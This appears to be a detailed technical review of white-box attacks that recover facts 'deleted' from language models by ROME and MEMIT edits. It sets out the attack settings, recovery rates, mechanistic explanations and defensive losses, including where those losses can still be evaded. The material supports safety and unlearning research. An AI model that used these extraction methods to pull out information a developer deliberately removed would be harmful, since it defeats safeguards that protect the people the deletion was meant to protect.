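With $k=2$ and $L=\{3,4\}$, Head Projection has a budget of 4. The two most probable tokens are "Spain" and "Madrid" at layer 3, and "Spain" and "dummy" at layer 4. This gives three distinct candidates, {Spain, Madrid, dummy}, and the attack succeeds because they include the deleted answer, "Spain". With $L=\{1,2\}$, the candidate set would be {the, a, Madrid}, and the attack would fail. It would also fail at the output layer, where the two most probable tokens are "dummy" and "the".

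For Probability Delta, one first subtracts each column from the next:

| Token | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| a | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Madrid | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| **Spain** | +0.05 | **+0.24** | −0.02 | **−0.23** | −0.05 |
| dummy | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.55 | +0.23 |

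This attack uses both rises and falls, with $k=1$ and $L=\{2,4\}$. "Spain" rises most and "the" falls most from layer 2 to layer 3. "dummy" rises most and "Spain" falls most from layer 4 to layer 5. The candidate set is {Spain, the, dummy}, so this attack succeeds too.

Each rule can miss an answer that the other would find. "Spain" has the second-largest rise in probability between layers 1 and 2, so Probability Delta with $k=2$ would list it. Head Projection with $k=2$ would miss it at layer 2, where it is only the fourth most probable token. Between layers 3 and 4, Head Projection would find "Spain", which is the most probable token at both layers, but Probability Delta would miss it because its probability barely changes. The largest rise and the largest fall between those layers belong to "dummy" and "Madrid".

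### Choosing k and the layers

An attacker with a budget of 20 tokens could take one from each of 20 layers, all 20 from a single layer, or something in between. Using more layers helps when the answer appears at different depths for different facts, and taking more tokens per layer helps when the answer ranks near the top but never first.

Head Projection is certain to list any answer whose probability exceeds $1/(k+1)$ at one of the chosen layers, because probabilities add up to 1 and at most $k$ tokens can exceed that threshold at any one layer. The threshold is 50% for $k=1$, 20% for $k=4$ and just under 5% for $k=20$. The same threshold applies to the rises in Probability Delta, because all the rises between two layers add up to at most 1. An answer well below the threshold will often be listed too.

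Patil and colleagues tuned the settings on 100 development facts kept separate from the test facts. They tried taking one token from each of 20 layers, two from each of ten, four from each of five, and five from each of four, and for each combination they looked for the layers that recovered the most answers. For Probability Delta, they also compared using the tokens whose probability rose most, those whose probability fell most, or half of each. Their published list has six settings, but two are repeats. They may also have tried ten tokens from each of two layers and 20 from one, which would complete the pattern.

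On GPT-J, Head Projection did best with $k=4$ at five layers, 17 to 21. Probability Delta did best with $k=2$ at ten layers, 8 to 9 and 16 to 23, using only the tokens whose probability rose. Adding the tokens whose probability fell may help little because a probability has to rise before it can fall, so many of those tokens will already be on the list.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer edited by ROME | Head Projection layers | Probability Delta layers |
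|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 6 | 17–21 | 8–9, 16–23 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 17 | 41–45 | 36–45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 7 | 23–27 | 21–30 |

Apart from layers 8 and 9 in GPT-J, the attacks read layers at least nine after the edited one. They find the answer in states that the model computes after the edited weights have had their effect. Finding it earlier would be no surprise, since an edit at layer 6 leaves the hidden states before that layer unchanged. The tuning doesn't show that late layers hold more of the answer than earlier ones, because the logit lens reads early layers badly and a search that uses it will favour late layers regardless.

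Anyone repeating the attack should check how the layers are numbered. ROME's code numbers them from zero, so GPT-J's layer 6 is the seventh. The attack layers seem to be numbered from one, since the highest numbers in the matching list of defended layers are 28, 48 and 32, the models' total layer counts. An error of one layer would probably have little effect on Head Projection, which reads five neighbouring layers, but it could have more effect on an attack with a budget of one.

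The instructions for the released code (InfoDeletionAttacks on GitHub) can also mislead readers. Their list of options gives $k=4$ and the same ten layers for both attacks, which would allow at least 40 candidates instead of 20. The sample commands further down use the paper's settings. Ecosyste.ms' *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), an entry in an index of open-source software, reproduces these instructions.

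A hundred facts is a small sample for choosing five layers out of 28. There are 98,280 possible choices, and a success rate near 38% on 100 facts has a standard error of about 5 points, so the chosen layers probably came out on top partly by luck. The reported success rates come from other facts, so this does not inflate them. If anything, the best possible choice of layers would recover somewhat more. Each attack also uses only one setting per model for both editors and every deletion objective, so an attacker who knew how the developer had deleted the facts might be able to tune it more closely.

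An outsider with the model's weights can also tune the attack without knowing the deleted answer. They can use the same editor to delete facts they already know, then check which layers the answers show up in.

### Recovery from GPT-J

The table gives the percentage of deleted answers that each attack recovered from GPT-J at $B=20$, using 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

| Editor | Deletion objective | CounterFact, Head Projection | CounterFact, Probability Delta | zsRE, Head Projection | zsRE, Probability Delta |
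|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Fact Erasure | 22.15 | 25.38 | 41.41 | 43.83 |
| ROME | Empty Response | 36.84 | 37.65 | 36.83 | 59.13 |
| ROME | Error Injection | 99.20 | 99.83 | 20.68 | 45.07 |
| MEMIT | Fact Erasure | 39.18 | 46.17 | 42.51 | 42.07 |
| MEMIT | Empty Response | 67.09 | 72.60 | 88.55 | 88.11 |
| MEMIT | Error Injection | 98.60 | 98.80 | 89.65 | 80.64 |

Excluding the Error Injection rows, which contain some puzzling numbers discussed below, the lowest recovery rates come from ROME with Fact Erasure on CounterFact. Head Projection recovered 22.2% of the answers and Probability Delta 25.4%, using a list of 20 tokens. These edits have a nearly perfect rewrite score of 99.7%, but that score measures only the model's output.

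Fact Erasure does better here than Empty Response, which left 36.8% of the answers recoverable by Head Projection and 37.7% by Probability Delta. But Fact Erasure changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 8.7 points, compared with 3.8 for Empty Response, so some of its advantage may come from that damage.

On zsRE, which of the two objectives leaves more answers recoverable depends on the attack. Head Projection recovered the deleted answer slightly more often after Fact Erasure than after Empty Response (41.4% against 36.8%), but that gap could be chance in a sample of this size. Probability Delta recovered it clearly more often after Empty Response (59.1% against 43.8%).

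That 59.1% is also a reason to run both attacks. Head Projection found only 36.8% of the answers on the same edited models, so a tester using it alone would have underestimated the leak by 22 points. Elsewhere in the table, the two attacks are usually within a few points of each other. Merging their lists would recover at least as many answers as the better attack alone, but would require a budget of up to 40. The gain depends on how often both attacks find the same facts, which the published figures don't show.

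MEMIT leaks more than ROME in most of the comparisons. The worst result outside the Error Injection rows is MEMIT with Empty Response on zsRE, where Head Projection recovered 88.6% of the answers, or 402 of 454. Patil and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Spreading an edit over several layers may leave the answer more exposed, or MEMIT's edits may simply be weaker. The second reason has some support on GPT-J, where MEMIT's rewrite score for Empty Response is 87.5% on CounterFact, while ROME's is 99.6%. (The zsRE scores are harder to use, because MEMIT has exactly the same rewrite score, 91.34%, for Fact Erasure and Empty Response even though the two use different formulas. One of them may be a copying error.)

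### How recovery grows with the budget

Patil and colleagues also varied the budget for ROME with Empty Response on CounterFact by changing the number of layers and the number of tokens per layer. The 18% recovery at $B=1$ came from Probability Delta, with one pair of neighbouring layers and one token. The next 19 candidates together added only about 20 percentage points, and further candidates added almost nothing.

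An attacker who can make more guesses therefore gains little by taking more tokens from the same distributions. For most of the remaining 62% of facts, the answer is not near the top of the lens readings, and the attacker can't tell from a longer list whether the answer is gone or the lens just can't read it.

The conference slides by Patil and colleagues put the curve's maximum of 38% at $B=10$, whereas the paper puts it at $B=20$. Both could be roughly right if the curve is nearly flat by $B=10$, and the paper does show it levelling off at about ten candidates on GPT2-XL with Fact Erasure. The rates in the tables are all for a budget of 20.

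### GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B

The other two models were tested only on CounterFact, and Llama-2-7B was tested only with ROME. The attack columns again show the percentage of answers recovered at $B=20$.

| Model and editor | Deletion objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | Fact Erasure | 35.57 | 40.86 | 97.32 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | Empty Response | 28.14 | 34.29 | 99.73 |
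| GPT2-XL, ROME | Error Injection | 99.72 | 99.99 | 98.03 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | Fact Erasure | 55.57 | 41.71 | 98.16 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | Empty Response | 87.00 | 89.71 | 99.95 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | Error Injection | 89.32 | 89.72 | 99.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | Fact Erasure | 15.93 | 25.95 | 98.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | Empty Response | 62.14 | 62.86 | 74.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | Error Injection | 64.86 | 63.14 | 75.11 |

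In GPT2-XL, MEMIT's leaks are harder to attribute to edits that fail to change the output. With Empty Response, both editors have rewrite scores above 99.7%, but Head Projection recovered 28% of the answers after ROME and 87% after MEMIT. Edits that look equally complete at the output can evidently leave very different amounts of information in the intermediate layers. MEMIT's edits may still change the network's internals less, and they did less damage to neighbouring facts (0.5 points, against 1.5 for ROME).

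When ROME edits GPT2-XL, Empty Response leaves fewer answers readable than Fact Erasure does, the opposite of the result for GPT-J on the same dataset. Neither objective is reliably safer, so a developer would have to test the combination of model, editor and objective they plan to use.

Llama-2-7B has the lowest Head Projection rate in either table, 15.9% with Fact Erasure. That result is less impressive because the same edits changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 16 points and on random facts by 3. Patil and colleagues had to alter several of ROME's settings for this model and still found the method less effective on it than on GPT-J. The 62% for Empty Response may overstate recovery, because its rewrite score is only 75%. In many cases the edit had not fully worked even at the output, so some of the recovered answers may never have been suppressed.

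### "Dummy" and "I don't know"

The Empty Response results above use the filler string "dummy". Patil and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment on CounterFact using ROME with "I don't know" as the filler.

| Filler string | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Neighbourhood damage | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dummy" | 36.84 | 37.65 | 3.76 | 99.58 |
| "I don't know" | 54.89 | 55.92 | 3.20 | 98.74 |

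Changing the filler raises recovery by 18 points, far more than chance would explain with 587 facts, even though the edit changes the output almost as completely and does about the same damage. The string a developer would want a product to display therefore hides the answer less well.

The paper reports this difference without explaining it. The length of the filler string may be one reason. "I don't know" takes several tokens, and the edit has to make all of them probable, while the attack reads only the position where the model predicts the first. With "dummy", more of the edit's effect may fall on that first prediction. Comparing several fillers of each length could test this guess.

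### The odd results for Error Injection

In the GPT-J table, Error Injection hides almost nothing on CounterFact, with recovery rates of 98.6% to 99.8% across both editors. On zsRE, recovery rates are again high with MEMIT, but with ROME they drop to 20.7% for Head Projection and 45.1% for Probability Delta. Since 20.7% is the lowest Head Projection rate on zsRE, Error Injection appears to be the worst method for hiding answers on CounterFact but, when used with ROME, the best on zsRE.

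The true answers may stay readable on CounterFact. Xie and colleagues found that attention heads in later layers can still carry the original answer after this kind of edit. But two of the numbers are hard to accept as recovery rates for the original answer.

On GPT-J after ROME, the Probability Delta attack recovered the deleted answer for all but one of 587 facts (99.83%). The same attack missed 18 and 19 facts in the two fine-tuned models that training had left almost unchanged. Replacing a fact therefore appears to have made the original answer easier to find than leaving it alone.

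The other is the 99.99% for GPT2-XL. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms set a sample of 700 facts for this model, and the rates for Fact Erasure and Empty Response fit that number (40.86%, for example, is 286 out of 700). With 700 facts, the nearest possible rates are 99.86% and 100%. A rate of 99.99% would require at least 6,667 facts, so this entry is either a typo or not a share of facts.

One explanation is that the test counted the injected answer as a hit instead of the original. This is an inference from the numbers. The instructions describe Error Injection as the run with neither the Fact Erasure nor the "dummy" option switched on, but they don't specify which token the attack scripts look for. If the scripts looked for the answer the edit was meant to produce, rates near 99% on CounterFact would be expected. *One Mask to Rule Them All* studied edits of the same kind, and in its logit-lens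 traces the injected answer builds up far more strongly through the later layers than an original answer normally does. In GPT-2 XL, injected answers had an average final probability of 0.87 after ROME edits, compared with 0.045 for the original answers in the unedited model.

Two other results count against this explanation. ROME's rewrite score for Error Injection on zsRE is 99.4%, so the false answer is the top output there too, and a test that counted it should have reported far more than 20.7%, unless the false answer became readable only after the layers that Head Projection examines. There is no obvious reason why that should happen on one dataset and not the other. Also, the black-box Input Rephrasing attack succeeded only 20.1% of the time on CounterFact after ROME with Error Injection. If it had counted the false answer, it would presumably have succeeded almost every time. However,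 Input Rephrasing, Head Projection and Probability Delta each have their own script, so the scripts could differ in what they count.

Neither explanation fits every number. Scoring each candidate set twice, once for the original answer and once for the injected one, would easily settle the question. Until someone does this, the 99% is poor evidence that replacing a fact leaves it fully readable. This doubt applies less to the other two objectives. Fact Erasure has no second answer for a script to confuse with the original, and a script that counted "dummy" as a hit would probably have reported much more than 37% for ROME with Empty Response.

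## Why the answer survives in the middle of the network

ROME changes GPT-J at layer 6, yet the attacks find deleted answers at layers 17 to 21, after the changed weights have had their effect. Some part of the network must carry the answer past the edit or produce it again afterwards. Research on how unedited models recall facts suggests several ways this could happen. Two later studies examined the internals of models after ROME and MEMIT edits, and both found that attention plays a large part, but they describe its role differently.

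### How a model recalls a fact

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what heads and MLPs each contribute to recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly.

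The first experiment blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the subject over a few neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

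By that time the subject's last token holds a lot of information. When it was decoded with the logit lens, close to half of the 50 most probable tokens were words related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark" for Iron Man. Early MLPs supply most of these words. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of related words by about 88%, whereas switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment.

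Attention then extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention block wrote the answer to the last position, meaning that the lens decoded the block's update as the model's final answer. MLPs did this in 31.3% of prompts. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent word.

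ROME interferes with enrichment by changing one MLP's output at the subject's last token. It leaves the weights that perform extraction unchanged.

### Routes that an edit leaves open

Many MLPs take part in enrichment, and ROME edits only one. In GPT-J, the layers below the edited one add the information they store about the Space Needle before the edit takes effect. The MLPs above the edited layer receive an altered input, but their weights haven't changed.

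Attention heads can also store facts. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights and found that, in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head mapped one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads contained such mappings, mostly in layers 24 to 45, well above layer 17, where ROME edits that model. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used the subject's initial token vectors instead of the hidden states each head would actually receive.

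Some heads promote the right answer without using the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which read the words expressing the relation and promote many answers that fit it. For the Space Needle prompt, such heads would promote city names, including Seattle. They could put "Seattle" on an attacker's list even if the model had lost the fact, so they contribute to the floor that a fair test has to subtract.

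Nobody measured these routes after a deletion edit, so how much each contributes to the recovery rates is unknown. The output can change even while they still carry the answer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If we ignore the final normalisation, a token's lens score is therefore a running total. Suppose that after layer 20 "Seattle" has a score of 8 and "dummy" a score of 5. The lens then gives "Seattle" about 20 times the probability of "dummy" ($e^3$). If the remaining layers add 1 to "Seattle" and 9 to "dummy", the final scores are 9 and 14, and "dummy" is about 150 times as probable ($e^5$), even though no layer lowered the score for "Seattle".

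### Layers that compensate for one another

Unedited networks also tend to restore an answer when part of the computation fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced the output of one layer's attention block or MLP with its output from a different prompt, then measured how later layers changed their contributions to the answer's score.

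When researchers disabled an attention block in the middle of the network, the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. In some cases another attention block contributed more than usual. The late MLPs, which normally push down the most probable token, also pushed it down less when it had lost support from attention. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

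Such self-repair could help a deleted answer recover, but the experiment differs from a ROME edit. McGrath and colleagues changed activations at the last position during a single run, whereas ROME changes weights and acts at the subject. ROME also optimizes its new value with all the later layers running, so the value must be strong enough to change the output despite any compensation from those layers. But the loss doesn't penalize the compensation itself, so the restored answer could stay readable between the edit and the output. This is an inference, since the study did not involve edited models.

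Layers also correct each other when nothing has failed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite in direction. So when the lens finds a word at one layer, the next layer may remove it.

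This pattern is unlikely to explain the recovery rates from 2023. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2. In the other model families, it was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, but the attacks on Llama-2-7B used the last third.

### Original answers that return when the prompt mentions them

Xie and colleagues studied edited models that revert to their original answers. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5 using seven methods, replacing each original answer with a new one. Then they added one of three prefixes to the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

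The table gives the percentage of CounterFact cases in which the edited model returned to the original answer.

| Model | Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 55.95 | 52.60 | 64.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 34.52 | 30.73 | 37.04 |
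| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 59.52 | 48.72 | 68.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 74.21 | 79.49 | 66.30 |

Without a prefix, these edits made the new answer more probable than the original in at least 98% of cases. Newer editing methods did no better. Edits made with AlphaEdit, which restricts its updates to directions that should leave other facts unchanged, reverted in 72.5% of the Llama cases with a Wikipedia summary.

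These percentages overstate how often a typical edit reverts, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had already reverted under at least one of three editors (ROME, MEMIT or an older method called MEND). The percentages are therefore not comparable with the 38% that Patil and colleagues recovered.

All three prefixes also contain the original answer, so an attacker who could write them would already know it. The prefixes can still show that a model retains a link between the subject and that answer. But part of the effect may not require retention, because a language model can copy a word that appears earlier in its context. If repeating "Chicago" made an edited model place the Space Needle in Chicago as often as repeating "Seattle" made it return to Seattle, the reversions would be little evidence that the model had retained the link.

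#### Where the original answer re-enters

These prefixed prompts were the longer prompts in Xie and colleagues' swapping experiment. Early-layer swaps at the subject's last token lowered the new answer's probability, but only later-layer swaps at the last position made the original answer more probable than the new one.

They then applied the logit lens at the subject's last token. The prefix slowed the build-up of the new answer there, particularly in layers 5 to 15, but the original answer still ranked below the new one throughout the early layers. So the prefix did not undo the edit where ROME had made it, and the original answer came in later from somewhere else.

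The original answer at the last position appears to come from attention. It was less prominent in the MLPs' outputs there than in their inputs, while a few late attention blocks made it much more prominent. When Xie and colleagues set the output of those blocks to zero, swaps at the last position no longer put the original answer ahead.

Individual attention heads explain only part of why the original answer survives. In Llama-3-8B after ROME edits, switching off every head that gave the original answer a lens probability above 10% lowered that answer's final probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, still well behind the original. In Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits, the original answer fell from 57.5% to 32.4%, and the new answer rose from 12.2% to 26.1%.

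Xie and colleagues also broke each important head's output matrix down into its singular vectors, which are the separate directions in which the head can write. In one head at layer 27 of Llama-3-8B, the most important 10% of these directions put the original answer among the top five lens tokens in 72% of cases, compared with 4% for the new answer. They had selected the directions for their effect on the original answer, which makes this contrast less striking. Removing the directions during a run is a fairer test. When they removed the top 10% from the important heads, the original answer's probability fell from 61.4% to 48.6%.

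### One mask that undoes many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* examines the same kind of edit without adding anything to the prompt. The researchers looked for weights that every edit depends on by training a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the edited matrix. They multiplied each edited weight by the matching entry in the mask, so each zero switched one weight off.

For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits. For MEMIT, they used a batch of 1,000 edits and masked only the last edited layer. The training objective favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model, and switched off few weights. They trained a new mask for each combination of model and editing method and tested it on edits not used in training. All figures are percentages.

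| Editor | Model | Weights switched off in the masked matrix | Original preferred after the edit | Original preferred with the mask | Same top token as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 65 |
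| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 | 60 |

The mask contains no information about the subjects in the test edits. When it makes the model rank "radium" above "krypton" again as Marie Curie's discovery, the information has to come from the rest of the model. The edits must therefore have left much of the original knowledge in place.

It is harder to say how much of the original answer survives, because the test compares only two answers. A model with no information about the subject would still rank the original answer higher in perhaps half the cases. Compared with that baseline, 82% is good evidence that the answer survives. On ten relations absent from training, the ROME mask reached 77% in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama-3.2-3B, which is not far above chance.

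Another weakness of the Llama results is that the original answers had an average probability of only 0.000025 in the unedited model, so the mask often reversed the order of two very improbable tokens. GPT-2 XL is a better test of whether facts survive because it gives the original answers far higher probabilities.

#### Why blocking the same weights prevents edits

The researchers next kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs these weights, although more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The baseline used no mask, so some of the drop may come simply from disabling a tenth of the matrix that ROME was editing.

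To find out what the weights do, researchers measured how much each attention block and MLP added to an answer's score. In edited GPT-2 XL, the contributions from attention rose sharply soon after the edited layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, they rose later, around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these peaks. With or without the mask, the MLPs above the edited layer contributed roughly as they had before the edit, except for a late peak in Llama that the mask also removed.

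The proposed explanation is that an edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject, later attention blocks attend to it too much, and this crowds out the original fact. The measurements support the strong signal more directly than the excess attention. They show how much attention blocks write towards an answer, and a head that reads a signal many times larger than usual will write more even if it attends to the subject no more than before.

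### Comparing the two accounts of attention

Xie and colleagues attribute the return of the original answer to late attention, while *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes attention as carrying the new answer and keeping the original from emerging. These accounts can both be true because the prompts differ. With a plain prompt, attention heads read from the edited subject and pass on its strong signal. A prefix adds another source, which contains the original answer, and heads (possibly the same ones) that carry this answer to the last position can then outweigh the edit.

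*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) partly supports the second account. It compares models before and after successful edits by several methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and finds that attention in the middle and later layers provides most of the push towards the new answer. But it finds that attention and MLPs together suppress the original answer in the middle layers, whereas *One Mask to Rule Them All* finds that the MLPs behave much as they did before the edit. So it is unsettled how much MLPs help to hide the old answer. Attacks on the middle layers can still succeed despite this suppression, because an answer can lose much of its score and still rank among the top few tokens.

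Both accounts are based mainly on edits that replace one answer with another, so applying them to deletion is an inference. The inference is most plausible for Empty Response, which formally replaces the old answer with "dummy". A strong "dummy" signal could dominate the output while the heads and MLPs that carry information about Seattle continue to contribute. Fact Erasure promotes no particular answer, so there may be no such signal for attention to amplify. But the attacks also recover answers after Fact Erasure, and neither study shows why.

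The closest evidence on deletion comes from a small extension of Xie and colleagues' study. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make chosen text less probable, to remove information about selected topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then searched for strings that made the model answer again and found 50 usable cases. Heads in the later layers were again active, and removing a tenth of the singular vectors from the important heads lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. This suggests that late heads also matter after deletion, but gradient ascent changes the weights differently from ROME, and the sample contains only successful attacks.

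### Whether depth decides what the lens can read

An edit doesn't change the hidden states in the layers before it, so it can remove the answer from the middle of the network only if it is made early enough. Even an early edit may not be enough.

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. They then tried to remove the chemistry by changing a single layer, and compared layers at different depths. Their main method was RMU rather than ROME or MEMIT. RMU trains the layer to turn hidden states for unwanted material into a fixed random vector, while keeping the states for other material close to what they were.

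In the table, accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the lens reading is the average probability of the correct answer. The removal training used English but not German, so the German columns show damage to a language that the training did not cover.

| Layer changed | Chemistry accuracy, English | Chemistry lens reading, English | History and law accuracy, German | History and law lens reading, German |
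|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before fine-tuning | 12.0 | 23.04 | 2.0 | 22.11 |
| None, after fine-tuning | 86.0 | 29.39 | 58.0 | 30.71 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.38 | 1.0 | 12.77 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 35.0 | 28.08 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 49.0 | 30.59 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 2.41 | 56.0 | 30.62 |
| 30 | 86.0 | 29.42 | 58.0 | 30.70 |

Changes at layers 2 to 16 removed the chemistry answers from both the output and the lens reading, though changes at layer 2 also ruined the model's German. Li and colleagues report that changes at layer 30 had no effect, even when they varied the training settings. They take the low readings at layers 9 and 16 as evidence that the knowledge is gone and not just suppressed at the output.

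The table may describe the end of the network more than its middle. Li and colleagues say they checked the lens at layer 9 and at the output. A change at layer 16 cannot alter the state at layer 9, so the fall to 2.41% must come at least partly from layer 16 or above. The table also contains no example of the problem that Patil and colleagues found, where the output looks correct but the answer is still readable inside the network, because the change at layer 30 failed at the output too.

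The low values are suspicious because a model that had merely lost what it learned from fine-tuning should return to about its earlier reading. For English chemistry, that reading was 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A reading of 1.5% suggests that RMU has scrambled the hidden states on chemistry questions so thoroughly that the logit lens no longer yields even a plausible guess. These states are harder to read with the logit lens, but they may still contain the answer in another form.

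ROME's results on GPT-J show that an early edit is not enough to remove an answer from later hidden states. The edit was at layer 6 of 28, a similar relative depth to layers 4 and 9 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the answers remained readable more than ten layers later. One likely reason is that ROME's usual loss acts only on the final output, while RMU's acts directly on hidden states. Li and colleagues also tried SimNPO, which likewise trains on the output. Applied at layer 9, it cut chemistry accuracy to 0% in all seven languages and did less damage to history and law than RMU. The lens readings in the table come from RMU models. Readings from the SimNPO models would better test whether an output loss can remove the answer from the layers between the edit and the output.

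## Writing a deletion objective that also covers intermediate layers

ROME's usual loss covers only the final output, so Patil and colleagues proposed two losses that also use logit-lens readings at earlier layers. The Head Projection defence pushes the deleted answer out of the most probable tokens at each chosen layer. The Max-Entropy defence makes the whole token distribution at each chosen layer as flat as possible.

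### Where the new loss enters

Both defences change only the search for the new value vector. With a trial vector $z$ in place, the search now applies the logit lens to the last position of the prompt after every layer in a chosen set $L$, which gives one distribution $D_z^{(\ell)}$ per layer. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L} g\!\left(D_z^{(\ell)}\right) + \lambda_{KL}\,D_{KL}$$

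where $g$ is the penalty for one layer, and $D_{KL}$ comes from the second term of ROME's original loss. The code instructions on Ecosyste.ms give this term the same weight of 0.0625 with every objective.

MEMIT searches for its target state $z_i$ with the same new loss, and both editors then update the weights as usual.

The gradient of each layer's penalty passes backwards from the lens reading to $z$, through blocks whose weights stay fixed. A layer's penalty can therefore influence the search only if $z$ can affect that layer's reading. In GPT-J, ROME edits the seventh layer (layer 6 when counting from zero), and the attention block in the eighth is the first that can carry the change to the end of the prompt. The eighth layer is also the first that the GPT-J defences cover, if their layer numbers start from one. MEMIT places its trial vector after the eighth layer, so the search cannot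 change that layer's reading.

The released code's instructions enable the Fact Erasure option with either new loss, but the paper's formulas contain no separate Fact Erasure term. The option may only specify which answer to remove, or it may add a second penalty on the final output. This needs checking before anyone reimplements the code.

### The Head Projection defence

The first loss penalises a layer when the deleted answer is too close to the top of its distribution:

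$$g\!\left(D^{(\ell)}\right) = \max\!\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

$D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's logit-lens probability at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_{k}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at that layer, and $m$ is a margin. The penalty is zero when the $k$-th most probable token is at least $m$ more probable than the answer.

The first column of the table below comes from layer 3 of the earlier invented example, where the deleted answer is "Spain". The other two columns are possible results of an edit, with $k=2$ and $m=0.05$.

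| Token | Before the edit | Answer pushed down | Other tokens pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spain** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Madrid | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| all other tokens together | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| second-highest probability | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| penalty | **0.13** | **0** | **0** |

Before the edit, the penalty is 0.30 − 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.13. Both edits bring it to zero, and an attacker who takes two tokens from this layer would now miss "Spain". If no other token has a probability above 0.12, "Spain" ranks third after either edit, so an attacker who takes three tokens would find it.

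A zero penalty allows the answer to keep a surprisingly high probability. At least $k$ tokens must each exceed it by $m$, and all the probabilities must add up to 1, so

$$D_{\text{answer}} \le \frac{1-km}{k+1}$$

With $k=4$ and $m=0.05$, the answer can keep up to 16% of the probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, no distribution can bring the penalty to zero if the margin $m$ is larger than $1/k$.

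The loss also does not rule out the Probability Delta attack. Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 0.21 at two neighbouring layers, while the answer rises from 0.01 to 0.16. With $k=4$ and $m=0.05$, the penalty is zero at both layers. But the answer's probability rises more than any other token's, so Probability Delta would rank it first.

#### Gradients through both terms

Patil and colleagues let gradients flow through both $D_{\text{answer}}$ and $D_k$, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the answer's probability or by raising the $k$-th token's probability. A change of one percentage point in either reduces the penalty by the same amount. If they had held $D_k$ fixed when computing the gradient (a "stop-gradient"), each step would have been computed only to lower the answer's probability.

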